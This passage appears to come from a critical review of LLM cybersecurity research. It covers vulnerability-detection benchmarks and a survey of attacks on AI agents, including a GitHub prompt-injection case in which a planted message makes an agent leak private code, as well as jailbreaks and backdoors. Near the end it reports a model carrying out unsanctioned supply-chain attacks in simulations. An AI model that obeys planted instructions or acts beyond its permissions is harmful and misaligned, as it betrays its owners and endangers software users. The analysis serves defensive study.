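Ferrag, Alwahedi and colleagues (2025) published the retitled survey, *Generative AI in cybersecurity: A comprehensive review of LLM applications and vulnerabilities*, in the journal *Internet of Things and Cyber-Physical Systems* in January 2025. Tamas Bisztray and Merouane Debbah were the two added authors.

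"Vulnerabilities" in the new subtitle means weaknesses in LLMs, so the word doesn't show that Ferrag had become more worried about attackers. The journal abstract lists prompt injection, insecure handling of output, poisoned data, denial-of-service attacks and adversarial instructions. The subject doesn't seem to have been new, since the conclusion of the January revision, which still had the old title, lists the same weaknesses. That conclusion gives the number of models covered as 35, while the revision's abstract gives 42, which suggests that the authors left the conclusion largely as it was in an earlier version.

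The studies dated 2025 are the clearest additions, since the May 2024 version can hardly have included them. The main tables of security applications list seven of these studies, all about defence: three on finding flaws in Python code or blockchain programs, and one each on satellite networks, communication between vehicles, ransomware and firmware (the software built into devices). In the firmware study, Liu and colleagues used an LLM to trace how untrusted input moves through a program. They found 37 previously unknown bugs, ten of which received CVE numbers. Ferrag and colleagues praise the method for being cheap and needing little human expertise, which would make it just as attractive to an attacker looking for the same bugs.

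## 2025 and 2026: vulnerability detection and the security of AI agents

Before Liu and colleagues published their firmware study, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023), in *SecureFalcon*, had already adapted Falcon, an LLM from the Technology Innovation Institute, to classify C code as vulnerable or not vulnerable. They subtitled the paper "The Next Cyber Reasoning System for Cyber Security". A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds software flaws, and ideally repairs them, without human help. For the 2025 journal version, they changed the subtitle to "Are We There Yet in Automated Software Vulnerability Detection with LLMs?"

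### What SecureFalcon's 94% measures

SecureFalcon is a cut-down Falcon with 121 million parameters instead of 7 billion. It turns a piece of code into a list of 768 numbers, *d*, and a final layer computes two scores from them, one for each label:

$$\text{score} = W^{T}d + b$$

Training sets the values of *W* and *b*, and the label with the higher score is the prediction. The training examples came from FormAI, with ESBMC's verdicts as the correct labels, so the model learned to predict what ESBMC would report, including its mistakes.

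In the 2023 test, SecureFalcon agreed with ESBMC on 94% of 20,061 samples. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 77%. The model caught 97% of the vulnerable samples but flagged 740 of the 4,528 safe ones, or 16%. That many false alarms would be a nuisance in software where most code is safe. If 50 of a company's 1,000 functions are vulnerable and the error rates stay the same, the model flags about 48 of the 50 and 155 of the other 950, so about three in four alarms are false. Ferrag and colleagues still concluded that SecureFalcon reduces the false positives of static analysis (scanning code without running it), without having tested a static analyser.

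A worse problem may be that the training and test data overlap. Ferrag and colleagues cite a study by Chakraborty and colleagues, which found that duplicated data undermines many detectors of this kind. The SecureFalcon team promised to avoid this. They divided FormAI's 197,800 flaws between training and testing, and after cleaning they had 55,374 vulnerable samples for training and 15,533 for testing. But FormAI has only 57,389 flagged programs. If each sample is a whole program, as the average length of 272 words suggests, at least 13,518 of the vulnerable test samples (87%) were also in the training set. A model could then score well by memorizing programs. The paper also calls the samples functions, and if they are, the overlap could be smaller.

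The settings also limit each sample to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). A quarter of the samples have at least 343 words, so the model judged many of them without their endings.

The journal version adds a second dataset, FalconVulnDB, which combines several existing collections and includes real-world code. SecureFalcon detected vulnerabilities in this dataset with 92% accuracy. It also identified the type of flaw with 92% accuracy. A random forest, an older method in which many simple decision trees vote, was 91% accurate at detecting whether FormAI code was vulnerable, compared with 94% for SecureFalcon. The random forest's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to identify the type of flaw, so the language model's advantage is mainly in that task.

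The claims changed less than the title, and both versions call the 94% "remarkable". The later conclusion drops the sentence about false positives, and Ferrag and colleagues now admit that SecureFalcon can't find zero-day flaws because it relies on known patterns. They propose adding AI agents that would "investigate and exploit potential zero-day vulnerabilities autonomously". Defenders have good reason to want this, since a working exploit proves that an alarm is real. But such a system would also be a complete tool for an attacker, and the plan includes no safeguards against that use.

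### Twenty-five tools on the same 250 programs

The journal version also compares SecureFalcon with three established tools. ESBMC found 87.5% of the flaws, Clang's static analyser 84% and Cppcheck 80%. On another benchmark from early 2025, ESBMC found 35%, Clang's analyser 9% and Cppcheck 13%.

That benchmark comes from *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), on which Ferrag is fourth of six authors. Security experts wrote its 250 short C programs by hand. The programs cover 25 types of software flaw from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each type has six programs with exactly one flaw and four with none. A model checker cannot look for many of these types, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, which partly explains ESBMC's fall. The fall also shows that a detection rate means little unless the reader knows what was in the test set.

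The authors ran 13 static analysers, two model checkers and ten LLMs, and scored each program as follows, where *r* is the number of flaws the tool reported:

$$\text{points} = \begin{cases} 5-(r-1)+B & \text{if the real flaw is among the reports}\\ 2 & \text{if the program is safe and } r=0\\ -r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bonus *B* ranges from 0 to 5 and is highest for weakness types near the top of a yearly list of the most dangerous ones. A tool that never reports anything scores 200, and a perfect tool scores 1,250.

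| Tool | Kind | Correct reports | Safe programs passed (of 100) | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | LLM | 126 | 60 | 73 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | LLM | 148 | 41 | 166 | 956 |
| GPT-4o | LLM | 136 | 45 | 116 | 954 |
| ESBMC | Model checker | 53 | 91 | 32 | 661 |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 45 | 79 | 49 | 634 |
| CBMC | Model checker | 18 | 100 | 0 | 536 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | LLM | 83 | 22 | 337 | 417 |
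| Splint | Static analyser | 23 | 36 | 1,027 | −598 |

The counts are more reliable than the scores, because some scores don't follow from the formula. CBMC made 18 correct reports, passed all 100 safe programs and raised no false alarms. With the full bonus every time, it would earn 380 points, but the paper lists its score as 536. The LLM counts have a smaller inconsistency, since o3-mini's 126 hits and 36 misses add up to 162 flaws in a set that contains 150.

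Even so, the best LLMs clearly found more than twice as many flaws as any other tool, though they also raised many more false alarms than the model checkers. The prompt may have encouraged those alarms by offering the models 5 points for each flaw and deducting 1 for each false report. If a model assigns probability *p* to a flaw being real, reporting it gains 5*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one in six. A model trying to maximize its score should therefore report even some flaws it rates as unlikely.

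Dubniczky and colleagues also merged several safe programs into a single program of more than 400 lines. The LLMs raised false alarms on it, and when the team hid one flaw in it, most models failed to find the flaw reliably. This was a preliminary check on models available in February 2025, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Letting the LLM guess and the checker prove

The best pair of conventional tools in CASTLE was ESBMC with CodeQL, which together scored 814, though the doubts about the scores apply here too. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) recommend a different combination, LLMs with formal verification, in *Vulnerability Detection*, an overview with Ferrag as third author. They use two small programs to show why.

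The first program computes a sum that comes close to the largest number its variable can hold but never exceeds it. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 all reported an overflow. ESBMC proved in 0.73 seconds that there was none. The second program is harmless but has a loop that runs a billion times. An LLM can quickly recognize that the program is safe, but ESBMC took 46 seconds to unroll the first million iterations and would have needed almost 13 hours for the rest.

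An LLM can help with the second program by suggesting an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, such as "the counter never exceeds one billion". The checker then doesn't have to unroll the loop. It has to prove three things about the suggested invariant *I*, where ⇒ means "implies":

$$\text{Start}(s) \Rightarrow I(s), \qquad I(s)\wedge \text{Step}(s,s') \Rightarrow I(s'), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(s)$$

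The loop is safe however often it runs if the invariant holds at the start, each step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. A bad guess only causes a delay, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Wu and colleagues built a system called LEMUR on this principle and proved that it never accepts a false property, provided that the checker is correct.

Tihanyi and colleagues sum up the approach as "LLM proposes, and formal tools dispose". It is the most convincing idea in Ferrag's verification work, since it uses the unreliable LLM where its mistakes do least harm. But when the LLM also writes the rules that a program must obey, the checker can confirm that the program obeys them but can't detect a missing rule. In the overview's main example, Liu and colleagues' system PropertyGPT used GPT-4 to write such rules for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often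 control money. It missed 20% of the rules that experts had written.

PropertyGPT also found 12 zero-day flaws, for which the researchers collected bug bounties. Someone else could have used the flaws to steal the funds held in the contracts. Tihanyi and colleagues mention the bounties but don't discuss this risk.

### Four ways to attack an agent

In June 2025, Ferrag returned to the subject of attackers with the survey of threats to AI agents, which sorts attacks into four domains. The mailbox assistant described earlier can illustrate these domains.

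Input manipulation covers hostile content that an assistant reads, such as an instruction hidden in an email, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In model compromise, the attacker has tampered with the model beforehand, for example by planting a backdoor that stays dormant until a certain phrase appears. System and privacy attacks try to extract or corrupt data, for example by working out whether somebody's records were in the training set. The last domain, protocol vulnerabilities, concerns the protocols that connect an agent to its tools or to other agents, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent discover and use outside services.

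The survey's attack categories are loosely separated. Ferrag and colleagues list the poisoning of documents that a model looks up under system and privacy attacks in the abstract, but under model compromise in the body. The classification matters for repair because removing a false document is much easier than retraining a model.

Their clearest real case involves GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Researchers at Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could post a malicious message in a public project and wait for somebody's agent to read it. The agent would then fetch data from the owner's private projects and publish it. Neither the model's safety training nor defences against prompt injection prevented this. Ferrag and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and narrower permissions, which the 2024 survey also advised.

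The other defences they describe are less dependable. Jiang and colleagues cut the success of one jailbreak by more than 74% by having a model look for the intent behind a request. The attack had worked over 95% of the time, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of attempts might still succeed. Patlan and colleagues tested agents that handle cryptocurrency and found that extra training protected them better than warnings in the prompt, at least on single-step tasks. For MCP, Ferrag and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's trust in each service over time and using cryptography to record where data came from. A record of origin would help expose a forged document, but not the GitHub message, because it did come from GitHub.

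Attack research can also improve defences. Schwartz and colleagues generated jailbreaks automatically and used them to train a detector, whose accuracy on one dataset rose from 5.1% to 93.89%. Criminals could use the same generator to produce jailbreaks for attacks.

### Success rates from 50% to 100%

Near the beginning of the survey, Ferrag and colleagues list eight attack success rates and call them "alarmingly high".

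| Class of attack | Target and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection adapted to the defence | Agents with tools, behind each of eight defences | At least 50% |
| Harmful request inside a harmless one | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Over 95% |
| Automatically varied jailbreaks | ChatGPT, Llama 2 and others | Over 90% |
| Jailbreak search that drops weak attempts | GPT-3.5 | 92% |
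| False cues in the agent's surroundings | Phone agents, best result with two weaknesses combined | 93% |
| Backdoor with several triggers | LLaMA-7B, after poisoning 3% of a training set | 100% |
| Encrypted backdoors | Agents | About 100% |
| Poisoned documents | Systems that look up documents, with five false texts added | 90% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because a "success" is a forbidden answer in one study, an action on a phone in another and a false statement in a third. The attacks also require different levels of access, since anyone can type a prompt but few people can alter a model's training data. The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works one time in five, a researcher who allows one try reports 20%, while one who allows ten independent tries reports 89%.

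Only three of the eight studies attacked agents. For several of the others, Ferrag and colleagues say the attack "could" also affect agents, which is plausible but was not measured. The lowest figure is arguably the most worrying for anyone who runs an agent, because Zhan and colleagues obtained it against working defences, and all eight defences failed once the attacker took them into account. The 100% figure for a backdoor mainly confirms that somebody who controls part of the training can control the result.

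In a table of related surveys, Ferrag and his co-authors list his earlier generative AI survey and note that it "lacks in-depth exploration of agent-based communication threats". The criticism helps justify a new survey, but it is fair, because the earlier one covered prompt injection mostly as a weakness of single applications, with little about agents that pass instructions to one another.

### Attacks by AI systems

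UAEU records research activity by Ferrag up to 2026 and lists his interests as LLMs, AI, cybersecurity, connected devices, blockchain, and testbeds and datasets. It doesn't name any papers, so it is unclear whether his 2026 work concerns offence, defence or benchmarks. By May 2025, dblp had listed seven of his papers from that year on language models, including one on flaws in Python code and one on reconstructing the timeline of a security incident. None has a title about attackers who use AI.

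During 2026, models became able to carry out long attacks on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because, as the institute points out, they lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms.

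Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would increase fourteenfold in the 18 months after Ferrag's agent survey. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

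Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out, based on preliminary evaluations, that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In his papers, Ferrag anticipated attacks on AI systems much better than attacks carried out by AI systems. He came closest to anticipating the latter in SecureFalcon, where he and his co-authors planned agents that would exploit zero-day flaws and presented them as a feature for defenders. The agent survey describes JailFuzzer, in which LLM agents carry out the attack, but their target is another AI model.

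General-purpose models now do part of the work that the plan described. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve discovering zero-day flaws in real software and hardware. A defender could use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. This finding fits none of the survey's four domains. Ferrag and colleagues assume an outside adversary who turns the agent against its owner, and much of their advice is about detecting that adversary's input. Input filters would not catch an attack that an agent starts without a planted instruction. Narrow permissions would still limit the damage, because an agent without permission to publish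 software couldn't release a tampered version.
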